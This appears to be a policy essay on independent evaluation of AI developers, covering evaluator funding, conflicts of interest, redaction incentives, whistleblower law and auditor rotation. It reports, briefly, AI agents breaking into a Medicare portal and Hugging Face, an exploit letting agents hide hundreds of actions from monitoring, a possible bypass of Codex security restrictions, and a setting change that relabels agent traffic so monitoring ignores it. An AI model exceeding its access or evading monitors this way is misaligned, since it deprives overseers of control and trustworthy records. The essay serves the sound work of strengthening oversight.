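The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that critics, including former White House AI adviser David Sacks, have questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Refusing the company's money doesn't resolve this concern, since people can favour a company for other reasons.

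Accenture's position is more troubling. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, Anthropic announced on 18 September 2026 that Faculty, Accenture's AI business, would test Anthropic's models and safeguards from inside Anthropic. Anthropic pays for this work directly, and Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building the capacity to do it.

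The two companies already did business together. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced that about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on Claude and that tens of thousands of its developers would use Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in its "largest ever deployment". PYMNTS's *Anthropic and Accenture Team to Help Businesses Deploy AI*, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, says the deal made Accenture one of Anthropic's three largest business customers. The companies also sell a joint product that helps other firms adopt Claude Code.

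Being a large customer gives Accenture some protection, because Anthropic would hesitate to offend it. But Accenture also makes money by installing Claude for its clients. If its evaluators found that Claude agents could evade monitoring, its consultants would find that service harder to sell. Moving the evaluation fee into a central pool would not remove this conflict.

Accenture also has a similar partnership with OpenAI, announced a few days earlier, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025). Having both partnerships makes Accenture less dependent on either company, but it would face much the same conflict of interest if it evaluated OpenAI.

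Accenture could also survive losing the evaluation contract much more easily than a small nonprofit could survive losing its main client. But size is not a reliable safeguard. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) gives the example of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts, and ignored signs of fraud.

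Individual evaluators can also have conflicts of interest, whoever employs them. Koivula and Tlaie point out that evaluators who come from AI companies may still own shares in those companies that they can't yet sell, and that evaluators may hope for a job at a company they assess.

The AI Evaluator Forum's letter, published on the same day as Anthropic's announcement, sets minimum conditions that METR appears to meet and Accenture does not. One condition is that evaluators have no "other significant commercial business" with the AI companies, and Accenture's joint business group with Anthropic is hard to call insignificant. The other two conditions concern ownership and rewards that depend on findings, and nothing public suggests that Accenture breaches either.

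METR's case shows that an evaluator can meet all three of the letter's conditions while the developer still chooses it, sets its scope and decides whether to invite it back. The ban on rewards that depend on findings also needs careful wording, because a literal reading might rule out bonuses for accuracy. In Gujarat, auditors earned more when their readings matched the back-checks, whether those readings were good or bad for the plant. A similar bonus would give AI evaluators a reason to investigate thoroughly but not to exaggerate.

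Nobody yet back-checks AI evaluators systematically, and doing so would be harder than repeating a pollution measurement because two competent evaluators could interview different engineers and reach different conclusions. But a second team could easily rerun a random sample of the first team's tests of a monitoring system, or read some of the same transcripts without knowing the first team's conclusions. While oversight remains voluntary, a developer could prevent these back-checks by refusing to admit the second team.

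### Who else could pay

Anthropic pays its own evaluator but does not claim that this is ideal. It acknowledged in its announcement that there was no settled way to fund independent evaluation, and The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation* reports that the company wants the money to come from pooled or government sources in the long run. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that Anthropic is paying directly because neither source exists yet. Anthropic also describes the work as urgent. Few organisations have the necessary skills, so a developer that waited for a perfectly independent evaluator with its own funding might wait a long time.

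This is a good argument for paying an evaluator, but a weaker one for letting the company that pays also choose and dismiss the evaluator. Anthropic could, for example, give several years' fees to an outside trustee, let the trustee pick the evaluator, and give up any right to cancel because of what the evaluator finds. None of this requires a new law or requires Anthropic to pick a major business partner. Anthropic was already discussing a pilot with METR that METR would pay for itself.

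The scarcity of capable evaluators may even help them, because a developer that has publicly promised to admit outsiders will struggle to replace one. Duflo and colleagues suggest that auditors care more about their reputations in markets with only a few firms, but add that, based on recent American experience, concern for reputation isn't enough without oversight. But AI evaluators also have very few possible hosts, so losing access to one would hurt them badly.

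Koivula and Tlaie propose a common fund that would select and pay evaluators for all the leading AI companies. Each company would contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. They estimated in 2025 that this would be $10 million to $50 million per company, so five companies would raise $50 million to $250 million. Anthropic's planned investment alongside Accenture averages at least $200 million a year, which suggests the companies could afford the contribution.

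Such a fund would stop a developer from punishing an evaluator by withholding its fee. But all the contributing companies might dislike the same strict evaluator, and if contributions were voluntary, they could threaten to stop contributing. A compulsory levy would be safer because it would remove that threat. Koivula and Tlaie want an independent nonprofit to run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. They suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, help set it up, so the fund would need firm protection from its founders.

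A single fund would also become a gatekeeper. Satya Nadella of Microsoft has warned against letting a handful of entities control oversight. If one committee chose every evaluator, its blind spots could affect every company's evaluation. The fund could reduce this risk by supporting several organisations with different methods.

In the Gujarat experiment, the researchers raised the money for the central pool themselves, so the results don't show how well a levy would work. American bank supervision is a closer comparison. National banks pay compulsory fees that fund the federal office supervising them, but they can't choose their examiners or withhold the fees after a bad report.

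Philanthropy currently lets an evaluator refuse companies' money, and METR has raised a lot this way. But Koivula and Tlaie consider philanthropy too unpredictable and too small to support the whole field. Donors also have their own interests. Those who give because they fear AI may be more impressed by alarming findings, which would push an evaluator to exaggerate. METR concluded that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, which is weak evidence that this hasn't happened at METR.

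Public money is more stable in principle, and governments already provide some. METR lists the UK's AI Security Institute among its funders and earns a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office, which oversees general-purpose AI for the European Union. But a government may want its country's AI companies to succeed, or may use their products, and it can cut the budget of an evaluator whose findings embarrass it. A mix of public money, levies and donations would probably be safest, as long as no funder could stop the work by withdrawing.

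### Invitations, duties and rights of entry

If a developer refuses a request, an evaluator working by invitation can only complain publicly, and it may then lose its remaining access. A legal right of entry makes refusal an offence, or at least something an authority can penalise, so the observer can ask awkward questions without worrying about being invited back. Charnock and colleagues cite American laws of this kind for nuclear plants, banks and meat producers, where the government appoints the inspectors.

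Laws can also require a company to hire an auditor but let the company choose which one. Gujarat's ordinary audit market worked this way. Audits were compulsory, auditors were certified, and the penalties for cheating were severe, yet the reports were often false.

Most of the current and proposed rules on outside evaluation of AI leave the choice with the developer.

| Rule or proposal | Force | Who selects the evaluator |
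|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Requires an annual audit | The developer |
| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | Applies to companies that sign it | The developer |
| EU AI Act, Article 92 | Gives the European Commission a legal power | The Commission |
| White House Accord | Voluntary | In practice, the developer |
| California SB 813, in its 2025 form | Proposed optional certification | The developer, from a list of approved bodies |
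| California AB 1405, in its 2025 form | Proposed registration of AI auditors | Whoever commissions the audit, from a state register |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, in its 2025 form | Proposed compulsory federal testing | The US Department of Energy |

Illinois comes closest to Gujarat's ordinary market. Under SB 315, which Charnock and colleagues list among existing regulatory requirements, large AI developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. They must also "annually retain a third party to perform an independent audit" of whether they comply with the law's requirements on these frameworks. This is an advance on a voluntary promise because a developer can't choose to go without an audit. But a developer that retains its own auditor can also replace it, and an auditor known for strictness may attract few clients. The audit also concerns compliance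 with the law, which is a narrower question than how the company's agents behave.

The EU Code of Practice sets out how developers can show that they comply with the AI Act. Its signatories commit to using "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" when they assess models that pose systemic risks. The effect of this commitment depends on what counts as independent. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) shows that in June the AI Office was still seeking expert advice on how independent and qualified the evaluators developers engage should have to be. Strict rules could exclude an evaluator with a large commercial partnership, but developers could still choose the most lenient evaluator that qualified.

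The AI Act offers a stronger alternative. Under Article 92, the Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a general-purpose model, and can request access to the model, including its source code. A developer could not remove such an expert by declining to renew a contract. However, the power concerns the evaluation of models, and it may not cover everything embedded evaluators want to examine, most of which lies in the surrounding systems, such as monitoring software and the permissions that internal agents have.

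The White House Accord of September 2026 commits its signatories to independent external auditors. The accord is voluntary, so a company that appointed a friendly auditor or dismissed a critical one would risk embarrassment but no legal penalty. A public promise to a president may still restrain companies somewhat, especially while several of them are watching to see who breaks it first.

California's SB 813, as its sponsor drafted it in 2025, would have the state's attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models, and certified developers would gain some protection in lawsuits. Approval would keep out the worst certifiers, but the approved bodies would compete for developers' business and might win it most easily by certifying more leniently. AB 1405 would create a public register of AI auditors, set rules for their conduct and provide a way to report misconduct. A register could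 make a reputation for false reports more damaging to an auditor, although Gujarat's certification system shows that this threat does little unless someone checks the reports.

The federal proposal, a Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would stop developers from choosing their own observers by sending their most advanced systems to a government testing programme. That would remove the commercial pressure towards leniency, but government inspectors can fail too. Gujarat's court introduced private audits because the state's own inspections had not enforced the pollution limits.

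A legislature could combine the two approaches. Illinois, for instance, could keep its annual audit and make developers pay for it, but have a public office assign the auditor at a fixed fee and send a second team to repeat part of the work. With so few qualified evaluators, the office could not assign them at random from a long list, as the researchers did in Gujarat. It could still prevent developers from choosing their auditors or deciding whether to reappoint them.

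## How findings reach people who can act

Even if a public office appointed the evaluators, the company could still stop or weaken their findings at several points without dismissing anyone. It usually owns the laptops on which embedded evaluators take notes. It also checks the draft report, decides which details are confidential and runs the systems that need fixing.

### From notes to a draft

When METR and Redwood tested OpenAI's monitoring, the laptops they used had to stay on the premises. Under that rule, a company that ended a visit after an argument could keep the evaluators' notes along with its own records. Charnock and colleagues want contracts to settle in advance who stores the notes and for how long. One option they list is escrow, in which a neutral party holds a copy.

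The evaluators then show the company a draft. This usually makes the report more accurate, because outsiders misread unfamiliar systems, but it also lets the company argue about wording. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, which carries reporting by Reuters, says METR and Redwood changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their Hugging Face report in response to OpenAI's feedback. They stood by their findings and said the report had lost nothing else important to their conclusions.

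Readers can't easily judge a change of tone. "Agents evaded the monitor" and "the monitor had a gap in its coverage" may describe the same event, but the first sounds much more alarming. An evaluator might accept the milder wording because it is fairer or because the difference doesn't seem worth arguing over. METR and Redwood acknowledged that they worried about deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents, and that this worry affected their judgment calls in drafting, editing and redacting.

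Charnock and colleagues propose giving the company a fixed period to point out factual errors and request redactions. If the two sides still disagreed, the evaluators could publish the disagreement alongside the finding. Without a deadline, a company could delay a report until its systems had changed so much that nobody cared about the findings. But some delay is useful. The summary of the OpenAI monitoring review came out 72 days after testing ended, and publishing the flaws before OpenAI had patched them could have helped attackers.

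### What the contracts allow

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence". Yet two unnamed people told Reuters that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators published. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said that it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. One of the sources said that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had moved on by 8 October.

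The terms that evaluators have accepted differ widely:

| Engagement | Control over the text | What evaluators can say about redactions |
|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood on the Hugging Face attack, published in August | OpenAI could redact any nonpublic information beyond an agreed description of the scope and terms | Whether the redactions mattered to their conclusions |
| METR and Redwood on OpenAI's monitoring, published in October | The evaluators agreed to publish only a broad summary, and OpenAI could redact sensitive information | Nothing without OpenAI's agreement |
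| METR at Anthropic, from October | Anthropic cannot veto findings but can require redactions in narrow categories | What kind of information Anthropic removed, and whether METR disagrees |
| Apollo at OpenAI, from November | OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | How the redactions affect Apollo's conclusions |

Wijk and colleagues open the Hugging Face report by stating that, except where the text notes otherwise, OpenAI "redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions". Readers who trust the evaluators can therefore trust that the report is not missing anything crucial, even though OpenAI had very broad redaction rights.

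METR and Redwood, which reviewed OpenAI's monitoring system, could not independently disclose redactions, so readers can't tell whether OpenAI left the public summary of their 61-page report alone or removed its worst finding. UA.News' *Evaluators find vulnerabilities in OpenAI monitoring system* reports that, according to the evaluators, the pilot was not meant to provide full public transparency. CNA adds that they expect future evaluations to be more transparent. A private test of this kind is still useful to OpenAI's engineers.

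METR's terms at Anthropic are the best of the four for readers. UA.News lists customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture among the things Anthropic can remove. METR can publicly question a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted material. It has also said its report will "openly describe the scope, access, and other limitations of our work", according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. But even a narrow category can contain decisive evidence. If a new architecture made a model's reasoning harder to monitor, METR might be able to say that a redaction was important but not explain why.

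Evaluators who are new to Anthropic get less freedom. The company told Reuters that it reserves the right to comment on and approve their reports while they learn how its models work and build a working relationship. This is a reasonable precaution against mistakes, but it gives Anthropic the most control over the evaluators who are least able to refuse its terms.

Apollo plans two public reports on its work at OpenAI, one on training incentives and another on testing, internal use and whether monitors could detect subversion. OpenAI can request redactions, including of the evidence behind Apollo's conclusions. According to thezvi, Transluce cannot publish results about models that exist only inside OpenAI. That is a serious gap, because models of that kind broke into the Medicare portal and Hugging Face. Goodfire will publish some of what it learns, but its assessments are mainly for OpenAI's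 researchers.

Companies sometimes let evaluators publish unfavourable findings. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument about the risks of automated research and concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion. Its criticisms included the small sample in a staff survey on which Anthropic had relied. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) notes that METR had also seen five passages missing from the public version.

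Two months earlier, METR (2026) had compared the public and unredacted versions of Anthropic's sabotage risk report and assessed the redactions, including whether it agreed with Anthropic's stated reasons for them. All these reviews concerned a document that Anthropic had written for publication. Anthropic would probably find it harder to give the same freedom to an evaluator who reads its agents' transcripts and finds something the company had never planned to discuss.

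### When hiding a finding pays

The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed in separate 1981 papers that a party with private information may have to reveal all of it, even if nobody can compel it to. Their argument assumes the party can stay silent but cannot lie, which roughly fits a company that can redact an evaluator's report but not rewrite it.

Suppose each finding has a severity between 0 and 10, with every value equally likely. The company wants readers to expect low severity. It can publish a finding or cover it with a black bar that readers can see.

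If companies redacted every finding, readers would assume an average severity of 5. Any company with a finding below 5 would then do better to publish it. Readers would soon realise that the redacted findings were all between 5 and 10, and would assume 7.5. Companies with findings between 5 and 7.5 would then publish too, so readers would assume 8.75, and so on. Economists call this unravelling. It ends with companies publishing everything, because readers treat any redacted finding as a 10.

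In 1985, another economist, Ronald Dye, showed that unravelling stops early if silence may be innocent. In his model, investors can't tell a manager who is hiding information from one who has none. A redaction can be innocent for a different reason, such as withholding a security detail that would help attackers.

Suppose that the company has to withhold 40% of findings for innocent reasons, whatever their severity. Out of 1,000 findings, it withholds 400 innocently, and these have an average severity of 5. It can choose what to do with the other 600. If it hides those above some threshold *t*, it hides 60 × (10 − t) of them, with an average severity of (10 + t) / 2. A reader who sees a black bar will therefore expect a severity of:

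E = [400 × 5 + 60 × (10 − t) × (10 + t) / 2] / [400 + 60 × (10 − t)]

A company whose finding is exactly at the threshold does equally well by hiding or publishing it, so E must equal *t*. Solving for *t* gives about 6.1. The company publishes about 368 findings, none above 6.1, and hides about 232, with an average severity of 8.1. Readers assume a severity of 6.1 for every redacted finding, so they overestimate the severity of the innocent redactions and underestimate that of the others.

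If *q* is the share of findings that the company withholds innocently, the general solution is t = 10 / (1 + √q).

| Findings withheld innocently | Company hides findings above | Share of publishable findings that it hides |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 0% |
| 1% | 9.1 | 9% |
| 10% | 7.6 | 24% |
| 40% | 6.1 | 39% |

Narrow redaction categories, like those in METR's agreement with Anthropic, reduce the number of innocent redactions, so more findings come out. But the most serious findings are the last to come out as the categories narrow. Even if only 1% of findings have an innocent reason for redaction, the company still hides a finding with a severity of 9.5.

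Evaluators have seen the redacted text, so they can tell readers which redactions matter. If METR says that one redaction conceals something important and the rest don't, readers can stop treating them all alike, and the company gains much less by hiding a serious finding. This works only if evaluators are willing to say so and readers believe them.

A company has much more reason to hide findings when readers can't see that anything was redacted. Suppose half of the areas evaluators examine have no problem, which counts as a severity of zero, and the published summary omits them. The other half each produce one finding, with the same 40% chance of innocent withholding. When the summary omits an area, a reader can't tell whether the area was sound or the company removed a finding. The company's severity threshold for hiding a finding falls from 6.1 to 2.6, so it hides about 74% of the findings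 it could have published.

An exit clause, which lets a developer block a report altogether, has the same effect if nobody knows the review took place. Charnock and colleagues describe a version that would still require disclosure of the review's purpose and dates, so readers could at least count the blocked reports.

The model assumes that readers know how common innocent redactions are and reason carefully about them. Many readers will not notice what is missing, so a company could get away with hiding more than the model predicts. But a company may publish more than predicted because it fears leaks or wants a reputation for openness.

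### Employees as the observer's sources

Some findings begin with what an employee tells the evaluator. For its review of an earlier Anthropic sabotage report, METR (2025) interviewed key employees and tried to indicate where its conclusions relied on nonpublic evidence. But publishing such evidence can require the company's help.

Apollo needs OpenAI to formally confirm (attest to) any employee's claim that Apollo can't establish independently. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can explain how that limits its conclusions. Readers can then see the gap, but it has many possible innocent explanations. For example, the employee might be wrong, or OpenAI might not know whether the claim is true.

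Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that colleagues close a certain kind of alert without reading it. OpenAI's records show that staff closed the alerts, so management may honestly be unable to confirm the engineer's story. Apollo could look for other evidence, such as how long each alert stayed open. If staff closed hundreds of them within two seconds, Apollo would no longer need the attestation.

Asking the company to attest to an employee's claim may also expose the employee. In a team of five engineers, a manager who hears the claim might easily guess who made it. According to CNA, METR proposed in October that developers allow private staff interviews, but a private interview doesn't protect employees much if the evaluator must later take their words to the company.

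Employees had a recent reason to worry about contact with outside evaluators. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, about a week before they went public on 8 October 2026. Two of them linked their dismissals to such contact.

Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR and Redwood's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. In a post that The Indian Express (2026) reproduces, he wrote that OpenAI told him it was dismissing him "because of the way I communicated with METR", but gave him no details and nothing in writing. He said that talking to METR was his job, and that he believed the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

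Balesni also worked on the Hugging Face investigation. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, an NPR report, quotes him saying OpenAI no longer trusted him because he "was speaking too much to third party safety organizations". He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denied.

Wang described a different reason, saying OpenAI told her that she had accessed an executive's email inbox. According to The Financial Express, she replied that OpenAI had given her this access for recruiting and that she had asked the IT staff to remove it when she no longer needed it. She said she had later opened a sensitive email by mistake and told the executive immediately.

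OpenAI said a thorough investigation had found that all three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It described a significant breach of trust beyond what they had discussed in their public letter. It told NPR that they had broken its policies more than once and that the mishandling was not limited to their work with an outside evaluation group. It denied dismissing them for raising safety concerns and said it does not dismiss anyone for that. It gave few details because it generally keeps employment matters private.

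In their letter, the researchers said Korbak believed he was following OpenAI's policies and norms while the company was still working out procedures for an unprecedented investigation. They said Balesni had kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing material. They also denied leaking information about OpenAI's model architectures to The Information, a technology news outlet.

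The public doesn't know what information OpenAI believes the researchers mishandled, which rules they allegedly broke, or what the investigation found about each of them. The *Wall Street Journal*, which thezvi quotes, reported from unnamed sources that they were accused of sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation. METR declined to comment on the dismissals. The two accounts could both be partly true, since an employee may break a confidentiality rule while sincerely trying to help an evaluator, and a company may enforce such a rule more strictly against its critics. There isn't enough public evidence to say whether either happened.

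The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissals as an excuse to pull back from outside evaluators. Instead, OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other organisations in November, although they got less access than Sam Altman had promised.

Whichever account is right, the dismissals could discourage other employees from talking to evaluators. An engineer who can't tell what Korbak did wrong, if anything, will probably say less to be safe. The researchers claimed former colleagues were already afraid to speak, and in their letter they asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. OpenAI said it agreed with the letter's recommendations.

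Clear rules would help, but they could also be restrictive. If OpenAI has to be involved before an unapproved employee talks to Apollo, the employee is safer from discipline but may be less willing to criticise a manager.

### What legal protection covers

Whistleblower laws mostly protect employees who report to an authority or to someone inside the company. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, bars developers of advanced AI from retaliating against employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. Those employees may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague in a similar role who has the authority to investigate or correct the problem.

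The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. A risk counts as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The Medicare breach fell far below these thresholds. California also has broader protections for employees who report suspected violations of other laws.

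METR is not among the recipients that SB 53 lists, so the law doesn't appear to protect an engineer for telling an embedded METR evaluator about a faulty monitor. The evaluator also appears to lack protection, because METR's staff are not employees of the developer.

Federal trade secret law covers more people but fewer situations. It gives any individual, which would include an outside evaluator, immunity under trade secret law for disclosing a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, if the sole purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. This immunity wouldn't cover publishing the finding, and a dangerous gap in monitoring may not break any law.

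The European Union's Whistleblower Directive extends beyond employees to self-employed people and to those who work for contractors and suppliers. Since August 2026, it has also covered reports of breaches of the AI Act. An evaluator working as a paid contractor for the developer would fairly easily fall within the groups it covers. It is less clear how the directive applies to an unpaid nonprofit, or to work done in an American office.

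None of these laws requires a developer to invite an evaluator back, and not being invited back may be the retaliation evaluators fear most. The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, which more than 200 researchers had signed by October, asks for protection from retaliation and independent control of findings.

Contracts can fill some of the gaps. Charnock and colleagues recommend a safe harbour, a promise that the developer will not sue evaluators for good-faith work within the agreed scope. Similarly, in cybersecurity, organisations treat researchers who follow a published policy as authorised to look for flaws. The scope needs careful drafting, because evaluators often find important problems just outside it. For example, if a test of one monitor unexpectedly exposed a way into another system, the evaluators would need to know whether they could document the problem or had to stop.

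The contract should also state that its confidentiality terms do not override whistleblowing rights. Charnock and colleagues want individual evaluators protected from their own employer as well as from the developer. An evaluation organisation that depends on a developer for access has its own reason to silence employees who want to go to the authorities.

### Who has to respond

A finding can reach the company, and even the public, without reaching anyone obliged to act on it. METR's public account of its March exercise at Anthropic describes no formal procedure for escalating problems that Anthropic declined to fix. METR may not have needed one on that occasion, because when it found a bug that left calls to subagents (helper agents that another agent starts) unmonitored, Anthropic fixed it in less than 24 hours.

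People can easily agree to fix a small bug. But if fixing a problem meant delaying a launch or switching off agents that hundreds of engineers rely on, the team responsible for the monitor probably couldn't approve that, and might not want to ask someone who could.

Charnock and colleagues recommend that every finding go to a named senior employee who is formally accountable for the response, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer. This stops a finding from staying with the team whose work is being criticised. But that employee may have reasons to play down the finding, or may lack the authority to impose an expensive remedy.

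Serious or unresolved concerns would therefore go to the board or another oversight body, such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. That body needs enough independence to disagree with management and enough power to overrule it. The evaluator also has to know that a concern is still unresolved, and one whose visit ended after three weeks may not find out until the next visit.

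Charnock and colleagues leave open what should trigger escalation. A simple trigger would be a deadline of, say, 14 days, after which any serious finding the safety officer hadn't resolved would go to the board automatically. The evaluators would not have to decide whether to go over their host's head, a step that could damage the relationship even if they were right.

The last step is to report to a government body. In exceptional cases, such as possible legal violations or imminent threats to safety, the evaluators could send officials a largely unredacted report. The public version can omit details that would help attackers, but officials may need those details to judge the danger. The contract would have to name the recipient and permit the disclosure in advance.

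Developers may be less willing to give access to evaluators who can report them to a regulator. Charnock and colleagues accept that reporting to a regulator may be hard to establish while assessments are voluntary, so they treat it as a later addition. Until then, an evaluator whose concern the board has rejected can publish whatever the contract allows or rely on the patchy protections for whistleblowers. The White House Accord doesn't help because it does not specify how companies should conduct independent reviews.

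### Checking that the fault is gone

A company can sincerely but wrongly believe that it has fixed a fault, so it helps if reviewers follow up. METR's 2025 review of OpenAI's tests on gpt-oss, a family of open-weight models, is a basic example. OpenAI had trained the models for dangerous tasks to estimate what criminals could do with them, and METR made 17 recommendations about the method. OpenAI reported that it had adopted nine and gave METR its reasons for rejecting the others. METR (2025) then read OpenAI's published paper and concluded that the company had at least partly addressed all six of the most urgent recommendations. In response to one of these, OpenAI corrected a biology test that had overestimated the models' performance and reran it on every model.

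Reading a paper was a reasonable way to check changes to an experiment, but to check a repaired monitor, an evaluator needs to attack it again and should vary the attack. At Anthropic, METR found that changing a single setting could relabel an agent's traffic so that the monitoring ignored it. If engineers blocked changes to that setting but left another way to get the wrong label, repeating the original attack would give false reassurance.

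Evaluators who lack time to retest everything can take a random sample. Suppose that a company reports ten repairs, two of which have failed. If the evaluators retest three at random, their chance of choosing at least one of the failed repairs is:

1 − (8/10 × 7/9 × 6/8) ≈ 53%

Retesting five would raise the chance to about 78%. The company shouldn't know in advance which repairs the evaluators will choose, or it could concentrate its effort on those.

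Charnock and colleagues want developers to publish which recommendations they will adopt, when they will adopt them and why they refuse the rest, and then to post regular progress updates. They also want evaluators to list unaddressed recommendations in a public report at least every three months. SB 53 sets the same quarterly default for developers to report their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal AI use. Readers could use both lists to see whether a recommendation remained open from one quarter to the next, even if the details of the fault had to stay secret for security reasons.

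## How honest observers come to miss things

An evaluator who can publish freely may still miss the most important problem. In 2012, auditors certified that a factory in Pakistan met a respected standard for working conditions. Within weeks, a fire there killed hundreds of workers, some trapped by locked emergency exits and barred windows. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) cites the fire as an example of what can follow when auditors get a factory wrong. Dishonesty or payment by the factory can explain failures like this, but honest auditors also miss violations, and a better contract does little to help them.

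### Familiarity

Short and colleagues analysed 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries. One large auditing company carried out all the audits between 2004 and 2009, mostly for foreign brands that bought clothes, accessories, electronics or toys. The auditors looked for violations such as child labour, pay below the minimum wage and blocked fire exits, and reported an average of 6.5 per audit.

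Audit teams reported about 4% fewer violations (6.2 instead of 6.5) when at least one member had audited the factory before. The drop was twice as large when the supplier or its agent paid. Factories' improvement over repeated audits shouldn't account for the 4%, although a factory's fourth audit typically found almost three fewer violations than its first. The study compared audits of the same factory and controlled for how many it had already had.

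A returning auditor may look first where they found problems last time and overlook new ones elsewhere. They may also have grown to like the managers and give them the benefit of the doubt. The study can't separate these explanations. It also can't show that returning auditors missed more violations, only that they reported fewer, because it had no back-checks like those in Gujarat. Some of the difference could come from newcomers who misunderstand a factory and report things that aren't violations.

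Training mattered more than familiarity. A team whose best-trained member had taken nine of the auditing company's courses reported about one more violation than a team whose best-trained member had taken two, roughly three times the effect of a returning auditor. The courses taught specific skills, such as spotting a manipulated payroll. Graduate degrees made no detectable difference. This suggests that practice at attacking monitoring systems may help AI evaluators more than general research credentials do.

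All-female audit teams reported about 6% more violations than all-male teams, and mixed teams about 7% more. Short and colleagues heard in interviews that factory workers, who were mostly women, talked more openly to female auditors, while some male managers found it harder to open up to women. AI companies have different workforces, but evaluators there also depend on people being willing to talk to them. An engineer might tell another engineer about a broken alert but not think to mention it to a policy researcher.

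The obvious remedy for familiarity is to replace observers regularly. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has generally limited its resident inspectors at nuclear power plants to seven years at one site. California makes companies that report greenhouse gas emissions change their verification firm every six years. Auditing firms have a reason to resist rotation, because people who already know a factory and its staff finish sooner and so cost less.

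Rotation also discards useful knowledge. METR's understanding of research at Anthropic changed several times during an 11-week study, so an evaluator who rotated every three months might leave just as they began to understand the company. Seven years, however, seems too long. An inspector's knowledge of a power plant stays useful for years because the plant changes slowly, but OpenAI was changing its monitoring even while METR and Redwood tested it. Within two or three years, an evaluator's technical knowledge would probably fade more than their friendships at the company. A posting of one or two years seems a reasonable compromise, though nobody has tested this at an AI company.

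Confidentiality makes handovers harder. After a three-week test at Anthropic, METR (2026) gave the company a 26-page report, but only some METR staff could read it, and only in redacted form. A replacement evaluator without access to the full report might spend days rediscovering the same flaws. Contracts should therefore let each evaluator read their predecessor's notes under the same security rules.

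Staggered postings would preserve more knowledge. If two evaluators each serve for two years and one leaves every year, one always has at least a year's experience. But the supply-chain study counted a team as familiar if even one member had visited before, so it doesn't show that adding one newcomer is enough. The newcomer should probably inspect some systems alone before a colleague explains which alarms are safe to ignore.

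### Relying on what the host supplies

An outsider can bring a new perspective to a company but still see only what the company shows them, which could easily lead to a mistake. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) illustrates the problem. METR agreed with Anthropic that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 contributing to a catastrophe through sabotage, but much of METR's evidence came from Anthropic's answers to its questions.

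METR asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, including that training had not penalised the model for revealing bad intentions in its written reasoning. Anthropic first indicated that training had put negligible pressure on the reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Anthropic seems to have made an honest mistake, which METR caught by asking a follow-up question. METR could not have caught a mistake on a subject that neither side had thought to raise.

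METR also wanted to compare Anthropic's answers with what employees believed. Anthropic invited volunteers through its internal messaging system and let METR contact them and other employees privately. By the time of publication, METR had interviewed only one person, whose account was broadly consistent with the company's. METR also could not directly check Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power had gone into the newer models. When it announced the review, METR said its practices at the time would not hold up against a developer that tried to game them.

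On-site access in 2026 made evaluators less dependent on the host's answers. When METR and Redwood reviewed OpenAI's monitoring, they could read the internal code. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found an exploit agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. They also found a possible way for OpenAI's Codex coding agents to bypass security restrictions and act with their users' full permissions. A questionnaire would probably not have revealed either flaw, because a company can't describe a vulnerability it doesn't know about.

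The Hugging Face investigation shows how much observers' findings can depend on who selects the evidence. On their first two visits, Wijk and colleagues worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had assembled by searching for signs of intrusion. They kept seeing the word "PHASEONE" and took it for a stage in one of the agents' projects. They learned that it was an agent's name only on the third visit, when they had about 1,300 transcripts. The name usually belonged to an agent that had coordinated much of the work.

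By then they could also test how complete the evidence was. They picked 100 messages at random from the agents' message board and looked in the transcripts for the action that had produced each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their collection produced well over 95% of the board's activity. Other evaluators could use one set of records to check another in the same way.

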